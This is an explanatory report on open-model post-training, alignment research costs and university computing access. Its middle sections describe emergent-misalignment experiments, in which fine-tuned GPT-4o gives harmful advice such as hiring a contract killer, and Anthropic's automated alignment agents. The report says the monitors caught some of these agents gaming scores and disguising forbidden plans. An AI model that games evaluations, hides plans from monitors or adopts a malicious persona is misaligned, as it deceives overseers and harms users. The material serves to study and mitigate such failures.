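SFT trains a model to imitate everything in the preferred answer, including its faults. DPO trains it on the differences between the preferred and rejected answers, so traits they share largely cancel out. Suppose both Qwen models ramble at the start of a solution, but only the larger one checks its result at the end. SFT would teach Olmo to ramble and to check, while DPO would mainly teach it to check.

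The experiment shows that answers can still be useful in comparisons with worse ones after they have stopped being useful as examples to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitating the preferred answers did harm because Olmo had already trained on better ones during SFT. The experiment doesn't show that a model can learn from teachers weaker than itself, since the model that wrote the preferred answers scored 13 points above the one that learned from them. The gains were also uneven, and the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

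Reinforcement learning recovered that loss. In another test on the 7B model, DPO raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, RLVR alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by RLVR raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the released 7B Think model took 286 GPU-hours for DPO and 9,760 for reinforcement learning, so DPO is a very efficient use of compute even if its true gain is only half as large.

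Treating the larger model's response as the better one is riskier for safety than for mathematics. A larger model usually reasons better, but it might comply with a dangerous request that a smaller one refuses, and the pair would then train the new model to comply. About 6 per cent of the prompts concerned safety, and the 32B model's safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3 in this stage.

### Teachers from elsewhere

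Olmo 3 is fully open, but much of what it learned in post-training came from models that are not. Most of the reasoning in its roughly 2.25 million SFT examples came from QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, and from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 32B also judged chat answers during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests for code and reworded prompts. Paying people to write that many SFT examples would have cost $22.5 million at the $10 per answer assumed earlier, more than all the computing in the table of development runs.

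Training answers taken from other developers' models can reflect those developers' values. Ai2 filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, along with answers in which a model named another developer. This filtering is also alignment work, and a team can only filter out the biases it thinks to look for.

argmin's *Open and Shut*, a newsletter post, asks whether a model can still count as fully open if closed models helped write its training data. Its writer says he is not a purist about this and calls Olmo a laudable example. For a researcher, the practical limit is fairly clear. Anyone can rerun Olmo's training on the published answers, but nobody outside Alibaba can find out why QwQ wrote them as it did.

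The openness that remains is valuable for research. Some experiments on open-weight models had found that rewarding random answers improved mathematics scores as much as rewarding correct ones. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions during pretraining, but outsiders could not check this. Ai2 therefore released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, using prompts filtered to remove overlap with the earlier training data. Researchers can use them to study the effects of rewards without wondering whether the models had memorised the questions.

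### Olmo 3.1 against its rivals

Ai2 itself ran 17 tests to compare Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with open-weight models of similar size. The table shows some of the results and the average across all 17.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 VL 32B Think | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
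| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 26.2 |
| Safety | 83.6 | 69.0 | 82.7 | 63.6 |
| Average of 17 tests | 76.3 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 65.6 |

Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen3 32B on average and came within two points of the newer Qwen3 VL, after training on about a sixth as many tokens as the Qwen3 models. But its lead over Qwen3 32B depends on IFBench, without which Qwen3 32B is ahead by 77.1 to 76.8. Almost 30 per cent of the prompts in Ai2's reinforcement learning required the model to follow precise instructions, and some of these came from a training set made to accompany IFBench. Olmo wasn't trained on the test questions, so the score is legitimate, but Qwen3 32B may never have been trained on that kind of task. Olmo was weakest on knowledge and hard science questions, and knowledge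 comes mostly from pretraining.

The most surprising result is that Olmo 3's safety score rose after SFT, from 64.8 to 68.8 in the first release and 83.6 in Olmo 3.1, whereas in Tülu 3's two smaller models it fell with each stage. The last increase came from three more weeks of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no category for safety. Ettinger and colleagues leave the safety gain out of their summary of what the extra training improved. Perhaps a model that follows instructions and reasons more carefully also recognises harmful requests more often, but that would need testing. Even Olmo 3.1 scored lower than K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, which reached 88.5.

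### How far behind open models are in late 2026

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to closed ones. Epoch AI estimates the lag at about four months. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust than their scores show, in which case users would notice a wider gap.

Fully open models are much further behind. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a model that the nonprofit-funded Marin project released in October 2026 with all the information needed to reproduce it. By Marin's own tests, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer considers it equal in quality to OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates gpt-oss to August 2025, 14 months before Snowball, which is at least consistent with Marin's estimate. Adding Epoch AI's four months would put Snowball 13 to 19 months behind the closed frontier.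 This range is probably too low, because the strongest models are far larger than Snowball.

The two gaps have different causes. A company that releases only its weights can train on data it bought and isn't allowed to publish. Feuer reports that very little good reinforcement learning data is public and that the open software for it is immature. Other new laboratories got round this by buying closed datasets and hiring large engineering teams to build private software. A fully open project can't publish a dataset whose seller forbids it, so it can't make full use of the market for expert data even when it has the money.

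Open-weight models also have richer backers. Lambert's lecture lists ten key open-weight models released between January 2025 and August 2026, nine of them Chinese. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that the American field remains small outside NVIDIA and the start-ups it has backed, including Reflection AI, which has raised more than $2 billion.

Arcee AI, a start-up with far less money, pretrained its Trinity model, which has about 400 billion parameters, in 33 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at roughly $20 million, in the same range as the $16.7 million of computing behind Olmo 3. Arcee's figure would be more than $12 per GPU-hour of the pretraining run, so it presumably covers other work as well. Trinity scored 91.9 against Claude Opus 4.6's 93.3 on one test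 of agents, but was 13 points behind it on hard science questions.

### Ai2 after Olmo 3

Within about a year of Olmo 3's release, Ai2 lost both its chief executive and Lambert, who had led much of its post-training. Explaining his departure in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert praised the institute and said it still had plenty of resources, but he also referred to a "rebuild" and wrote that he had not managed to start another big post-training project since Olmo 3. He thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further behind.

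Lambert then set up Trillium Labs, a new post-training nonprofit (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*). At Cornell in November, he compared post-training to pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when the best work was moving out of reach for most researchers. He thought the problem could be solved, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

Ai2 has continued to release open models, including Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. That December, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a fully open research agent. The agent has 4 billion parameters, an eighth as many as Olmo 3's largest model, and was trained entirely in simulated search environments that Ai2 generated automatically. Such a project may well be a sensible use of a nonprofit's money, since it needs much less computing than a new general-purpose model family, but it does not replace the next Olmo.

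Lambert's account shows how much a fully open model project depends on a few people. He recalls that during Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 he sent 40 per cent more internal messages than anyone else at Ai2, and that colleagues gave him an award for herding cats. Researchers with those skills can earn far more at a closed laboratory. Lambert writes that he nearly took such a job himself, and that scientists can't easily find support for work aimed at the public good. He is describing an institution he chose to leave, and its troubles alone can't show that fully open models are unsustainable.

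Publishing everything protects against part of this loss. Olmo's data, software and intermediate models remain available, whereas outsiders have nothing to continue from when a closed laboratory's team breaks up. Lambert describes meeting many graduate students at one university who were building on Olmo's releases. But a published recipe soon becomes outdated. Olmo 3's does not include training on the long software tasks that now use so much of the leading laboratories' computing, and working out how to add them would require another round of development runs.

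Funders should therefore budget for a series of models. Public grants have covered some of Ai2's computing. A one-off grant of $2.75 million would pay for the final run of a model like Olmo 3 Think, but only if someone else had already paid for the experiments. Keeping a fully open family of models current would take closer to the full $16.7 million in computing for each generation, and a team that stays long enough to use what it learned from the previous generation.

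## Alignment research by a small team and by a laboratory's automated agents

Each new generation of a fully open model costs millions of dollars to build, but researchers studying why models misbehave can often use a model that someone else has built. In February 2025 a team led by Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, California, reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which the team called emergent misalignment. In August 2026 a group supported by Anthropic reported that AI agents, costing about $4 an hour each, had found ways to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour. Both projects relied on models that a company controls and probably cost much less than Olmo 3.

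### Emergent misalignment

Betley's team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload examples and pay for SFT without seeing the model's weights. The trained version wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, whereas the original hardly ever did.

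The researchers then asked the trained model about other things. It told a bored user to take expired medicines and suggested a contract killer to a woman tired of her husband, as El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) recounts. About 20 per cent of its answers to the test questions were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time after the same kind of training.

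Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the team also trained models on two comparison datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had openly requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The educational dataset is the more informative comparison because it suggests that flawed code alone was not enough, and that the harm came from what the insecure answers implied about the assistant's intentions. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a later study of open models found some misalignment after training on educational data, so this comparison is less clear-cut than it first appeared.

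The effect is real, but less common than the press reports suggest. The 20 per cent rate is high because it comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the same eight questions, they classed 7.5 per cent of the answers as misaligned, against 0.2 per cent after training on secure code.

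*Nature* published the original study on 14 January 2026, eleven months after the preprint. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* had already presented the company's own investigation in June 2025. Wang and colleagues, who carried out that investigation, published it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What open weights made possible

OpenAI's service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning. They tried training it on the dataset in slices, but small slices had no measurable effect and large ones went past the moment they were looking for. They could not study Anthropic's or Google's models at all because, by their account, neither company offers fine-tuning.

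Schreiber and Goldstein used open-weight models, so they could save a copy every five training steps. They took 12 models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and trained one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse than the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this test in both runs, and three other models met it in one. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, though Schreiber and Goldstein concede that a couple of the largest models may account for most of the correlation.

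Other researchers had found the effect in much smaller models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues experimented that year with models as small as half a billion parameters, and got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from one with 14 billion. The choice of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein saw no effect in Llama 3.3 70B after training on insecure code, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the same model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Bad advice is closer than code to the subjects of the test questions, so part of that increase may be the model repeating what it had just learned.

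The saved copies suggested that stopping training early would be a cheap remedy. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill and avoided the wider misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining.

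In their own results, however, early stopping with medical advice never prevented misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the skill. In Qwen3-235B, early stopping also partly hid the problem. When they gave the early-stopped model hostile instructions, such as a command to be evil, between 43 and 48 per cent of its answers were misaligned, nearly as many as from the fully trained version and about twice as many as from the version trained on secure code.

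### What OpenAI could see inside GPT-4o

Outsiders could show when GPT-4o became misaligned, but only OpenAI could examine its internals for the cause. Wang and colleagues first extended the experiment by having GPT-4o write bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these sets made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They got much the same result with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, an internal version without safety training. They also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning.

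To find the mechanism, they used the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the network. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds these lists from a small selection of recurring patterns, called features. It had 2.1 million features and used 64 for each token. Some features match things a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

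The researchers ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training. For each feature *i* they calculated

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ before}}$$

where *ā_i* is the feature's average strength. A feature that rose from 0.1 to 0.9 (invented figures) would have a Δ of 0.8 and rank far above one that rose from 0.5 to 0.6.

A rise doesn't prove that a feature causes misalignment, so the researchers tested 1,000 features that had risen strongly. They added a multiple of each feature's pattern to the activations while the model wrote its answer, a technique called steering. For ten features, adding the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters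 and to prompts that tell a model to play such a character.

They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on insecure code rewards any change that makes insecure code more likely. Acting more like a malicious character is one such change, and it brings the character's other habits with it. Some of the misaligned reasoning models fit this account well, since their written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". But this is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identified other features that weaken in misaligned models, and strengthening some of them restored better behaviour.

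Examining the model's internal features also helped detect misalignment early. GPT-4o became misaligned when a quarter of a health dataset was subtly wrong advice, but the toxic persona feature had already strengthened at 5 per cent, when ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. Repair was also easy. Training a misaligned GPT-4o for 35 updates, with four secure-code examples in each, reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent. But the researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and their training runs were short. Finding an unknown fault after months of post-training would be much harder.

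### What the experiments cost

Most of this work used very little computing. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a comparable fine-tuning run takes 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200. At $2 per GPU-hour, one run would cost $0.67–2.50, and ten runs on each of three datasets (insecure, secure and educational) would cost $20–75. The largest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested need many GPUs at once and cost far more.

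OpenAI's service is more expensive. At an assumed $25 per million training tokens and 500 tokens per example, one pass over 6,000 examples costs $75, and thirty runs cost $2,250. Grading is an additional cost. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated over a million answers, which would cost about $10,000 at Lambert's upper limit of one cent per AI label. Wages probably exceed these costs combined, since four people working for three months at the previously assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $200,000 in total.

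The sparse autoencoder was a larger undertaking. OpenAI trained it on activations from 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. An outside estimate puts GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, and the activations came from its middle layer, so each token had to pass through only about half of them. At roughly two calculations per parameter and the chip speed assumed earlier for OpenAI's training, collecting the activations would take

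$$\frac{2 \times 100 \text{ billion} \times 136 \text{ billion}}{4 \times 10^{14} \text{ per second} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}} \approx 18{,}900 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or about $38,000. That leaves out the training of the autoencoder itself and any failed attempts. A nonprofit could raise such a sum, but OpenAI doesn't sell GPT-4o's activations.

| Step | Access required |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-4o on insecure code and questioning it | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
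| Testing a gentler training setting on GPT-4o | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Comparing copies of a model from different points in training | Open weights |
| Steering a misaligned model through its activations | Open weights |
| Repeating the experiment on GPT-4o without safety training | An internal OpenAI model |
| Finding the persona features in GPT-4o | GPT-4o's activations |

Outsiders can use OpenAI's method on other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked features in the same way but took many of the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, and used GPT-5-mini to write the rest. Others did not have to invent the method because OpenAI had published it, and public tools reduced the expense of applying it.

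### Agents that look for a fix

Betley's team discovered a failure that nobody was measuring. Many other failures already have public tests, and fixing them involves a slow cycle of proposing a method, training a model and checking the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 carry out this cycle. Anthropic first released the study in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The lead author, Chen Yueh-Han, did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers.

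The agents worked on one failure at a time, each in a small open-weight model:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
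| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Meets the letter of a goal but not what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
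| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200. The agents were not allowed to use test data or copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before it ran.

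A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improved from 40 to 85 per cent would have closed 0.45/0.60 = 75 per cent of the gap. The overall result was the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* results. If a method closed 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 60 per cent, but the geometric mean would be 42. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving the model on the easiest test alone. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

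Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost all the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When Chen and colleagues had agents work towards only one test instead of several, the improvement did not generalize. The agents therefore needed many kinds of public tests, which people had built.

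### Why it was not a contest with the human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average.

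Anthropic doesn't regard this as a direct comparison, because the volunteers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure and learned from every result. Picking the best of 150 slightly noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The volunteers may not have been the strongest researchers available, and they may have had less reason to try hard than someone at a frontier laboratory.

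The headline figures exaggerate the difference further. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 per cent, but this compares the average of the agents' best results from several runs with the average of six people's ideas. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. If that is a relative difference, the best person closed around 70 per cent of the gap with a single untested idea.

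A second experiment is more useful for deciding how to divide the work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30, with about the same results. But all the agents had read the same survey of published research, so the test can't show that they can do without human ideas. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, and 95 per cent of those for power seeking used preference training, mostly DPO, which came from academic research. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the result from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

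### The price of an agent

An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for using Claude, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960 in fees. If each also kept a GPU busy all that time at $2 an hour (probably a little low for an H200), one failed attempt would cost $1,440. One person's eight hours cost $1,200.

That sum covers only the final search, much as the announced cost of a model covers its final training run. It leaves out the literature survey, the monitoring, the AI judges, and the months that people presumably spent building the system and checking that the tests measured what they should. Since Anthropic has released the system's code, another group could reuse much of that work.

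Anthropic's agents had already worked on a harder problem that spring. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes their research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this problem, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, while people recovered 23 per cent in seven days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost $18,000 in computing, or about $22 an hour, according to press accounts. Claw Times adds that there were only two human researchers, a very small sample. The $4 rate in the later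 study covers only fees for Claude, so it doesn't show that agents became five times cheaper.

In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described a smaller system, an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. The researchers also released its code.

### The test on Claude itself

Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on a commercial model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 training sets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, as measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent of it.

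Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, which implies that the company normally uses more than 30 million examples. The paper makes a more modest comparison with Tülu 3's 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2's 1.4 million human comparisons. Both comparisons count examples but leave out the cost of finding them. The 50 other training sets were used in development runs on a frontier model. The early version of Opus had also already received some training on alignment-related data. Production training has to prevent many failures besides these ten, and the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success. The result does show that a good search can achieve a surprising amount with few examples when the target is precise. Whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning is unknown.

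### Whether agents widen the gap

A laboratory that can automate alignment research can start new projects by using more computing instead of hiring a person for each one, and it has far more computing than anyone else. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about 300 times the $16.7 million of computing used for Olmo 3. If research output rose in proportion to computing, the leading laboratories would soon be doing nearly all alignment research.

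The Opus experiment is the best evidence for this view. Only Anthropic had the unreleased model, and only a company like it could afford to train one dozens of times in three days. Laboratories can also use a new model as a researcher before anyone else can buy it. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during tasks that last days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and money would matter more.

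The main experiments, however, suggest that small teams can also use automated agents for this research. They used a Claude model at the prices customers pay, small models that anyone can download, and one GPU per agent. With $10,000, a university group could search for fixes to six or seven failures at $1,440 each, or pay for 67 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. The agents stopped when their results levelled off, and larger training sets did not improve the scores. A laboratory that put a thousand agents on the same failure would probably gain little over a group with five.

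That evidence is about price, though, and none of these studies was done by a small group working alone. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's money and expertise. An independent team would have to use the released code to show how useful the agents are to outsiders. Such a team might also have to consider the ban on using Claude to develop competing models. It is unclear whether the ban applies when an agent designs the training of an open model but supplies none of the answers used in that training.

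Checking the agents' work could be the larger expense. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had scored the same method again in the hope of a luckier result, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A few agents tried to disguise forbidden plans. These figures cover only the cheating that Anthropic caught, and the monitor was another copy of the model it was checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where no reliable test exists, research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Both a small group with cheap agents and a laboratory could produce more such research than they have time to read.

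These agents, as they were set up, could not have discovered emergent misalignment, because in January 2025 there was no test for it and so no score to improve. Somebody had to ask a model trained on bad code what it would do as ruler of the world, and take the answer seriously. Now that the questions are public, an agent could spend a weekend looking for a better remedy than early stopping. For failures that people can already measure, cheap agents seem more likely to narrow the gap between small teams and laboratories than to widen it, at least on small models. The laboratories' lead will probably grow in research on the newest commercial models. Small groups also still need computing power for their experiments, and many universities have few suitable GPUs or depend on credits from the companies whose models they study.

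## Computing and model access in universities: surveys and subsidy programmes

Even cheap automated research needs a GPU for each agent and a model to work on. Most evidence about what universities have comes from surveys of researchers and from the hardware they list in their papers. These sources agree fairly well about the typical project, but less well about how far universities lag behind companies.

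### Four GPUs for a few days

Two figures often cited in discussions of academic computing are that a typical researcher can use about four GPUs at a time and that 85 per cent have no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Both come from a survey that a team at Brown University ran for three weeks in April 2024. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries, about 60 per cent of them PhD students. The team recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack groups shared between universities. Even if the sample were random, the true share without a cloud budget could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 92 per cent. It was not random, and people short of GPUs may be more willing to answer questions about them.

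The survey's figure of four GPUs refers to what one person or project could use, not to a whole department's cluster. Most respondents could keep their GPUs for days at a time. The better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only a tenth had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower, and one respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national cluster of 10,000 H100s.

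The missing cloud budgets are less alarming than they sound, because buying hardware is often cheaper than renting it. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s at less than $200,000, and the cost of reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. A university with a good cluster may therefore give its researchers no money for the cloud.

The GPU-hours from the earlier cases show what four GPUs can do.

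| Work | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thirty training runs on emergent misalignment | 10–38 | 3–9 hours |
| One search by five of Anthropic's agents | 240 | 2.5 days |
| Final runs of Tülu 3 8B | 792 | 8 days |
| Last part of post-training, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 4,169 | 6 weeks |
| Last part of post-training, Olmo 3 32B Think | 96,561 | 2.8 years |
| All computing for Olmo 3 | 8.3 million | 238 years |

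The hours in the table are for H100s or newer chips. In the Brown team's benchmarks, four A100s took about twice as long as four H100s to train a small model, so most academics would have to wait longer. Four GPUs also can't train a model that doesn't fit in their memory. But a typical academic can repeat the emergent misalignment experiments on a small open model overnight, and can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter assistant in a couple of weeks if nothing goes wrong.

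Good software makes up for some of the missing hardware. Pythia-1B, a small open language model, originally took 64 GPUs three days to pretrain, or 192 GPU-days. The Brown team timed a few training steps and projected that four A100s would need 41 days with standard settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best combination of settings it found. The same method gives 170 days for the version with 6.9 billion parameters.

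### What published papers report

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, identified 6,517 papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract the hardware details. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, which matches the Brown survey even though the method was quite different.

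The mean was 46. A few very large projects can raise the mean this far above the median. If 99 papers use four GPUs each and one uses 4,000, the median is 4 and the mean is 44. The median is a good measure of ordinary research but gives almost no information about the largest projects.

The published numbers are also incomplete. Only 16.5 per cent of the papers gave a number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's own account for 140 papers. In 46 per cent of these, the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 per cent, fewer. Some authors explained that they had left out development runs, meaning experiments that did not make it into the final paper.

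A third study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For the 38.5 per cent that gave both the type and number of GPUs, it multiplied the number by the chip's peak speed and kept the largest set-up in each paper. The median total speed rose from 91 trillion calculations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is equivalent to about four A100s at roughly 310 trillion each. In 2025, fewer than one in eight of the papers that gave a GPU count listed nine or more.

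### Why one survey found no gap between universities and companies

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States in spring and summer 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. Academics had spent significantly less than industry researchers on computing for their most demanding recent project, but the team found no meaningful difference in GPU-hours.

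That result is only weak evidence that the two groups' resources differed, and it does not show that they were equal. The p-value was 0.2, so if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about a fifth of the time. Only 332 people reported their GPU-hours, presumably from memory in many cases.

GPU-hours also don't account for differences in chip speed. An RTX 3090, the gaming card common in universities, performs up to 70 trillion calculations per second, less than a quarter of an A100's rate. Two researchers who each report 1,000 hours may therefore have done very different amounts of computing. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge this but consider GPU-hours more reliable than dollar figures, because many academics use machines that their university has already paid for and may report a cost of zero. Their argument is reasonable,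 but both measures still have a serious flaw. When Chen and colleagues took chip speed into account, papers with industry authors did report more capacity, even after adjusting for year, conference and topic.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. The Georgetown team listed 27,172 authors from leading journals and conferences, and 3,894 industry researchers. If it invited all of them, fewer than 2 per cent took part. Most people who work on AI in industry do not train frontier models, so a sample of 120 of them is weak evidence about the few hundred who do. The academics on the list had already published in good venues, so it would miss students who gave up on a project for lack of GPUs, or never started one.

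Researchers also plan around the machines they have. Someone with four GPUs will usually choose a question they can answer with four GPUs, and may then truthfully report that computing was not the main obstacle. In the Georgetown survey, 43 per cent of respondents had never rejected a project because of insufficient computing, but 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason in the previous two years. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

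The surveys therefore conflict less than they appear to. Ordinary researchers at companies and universities may well use similar amounts of computing, while a few laboratories use thousands of times more. A survey of typical researchers would not reveal that gap.

Asked what they would do first if their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent of the Georgetown respondents said they would hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy computing.

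### Does more computing lead to better research?

Chen and colleagues compared each paper's hardware with its citations and awards. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90 per cent of all reported capacity, but only 27–32 per cent of citations and 20–33 per cent of awards. Of these papers, 14.5 per cent were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. After adjustment for topic, year and other characteristics, a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher within the paper's field. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a per cent more of the variation in citations.

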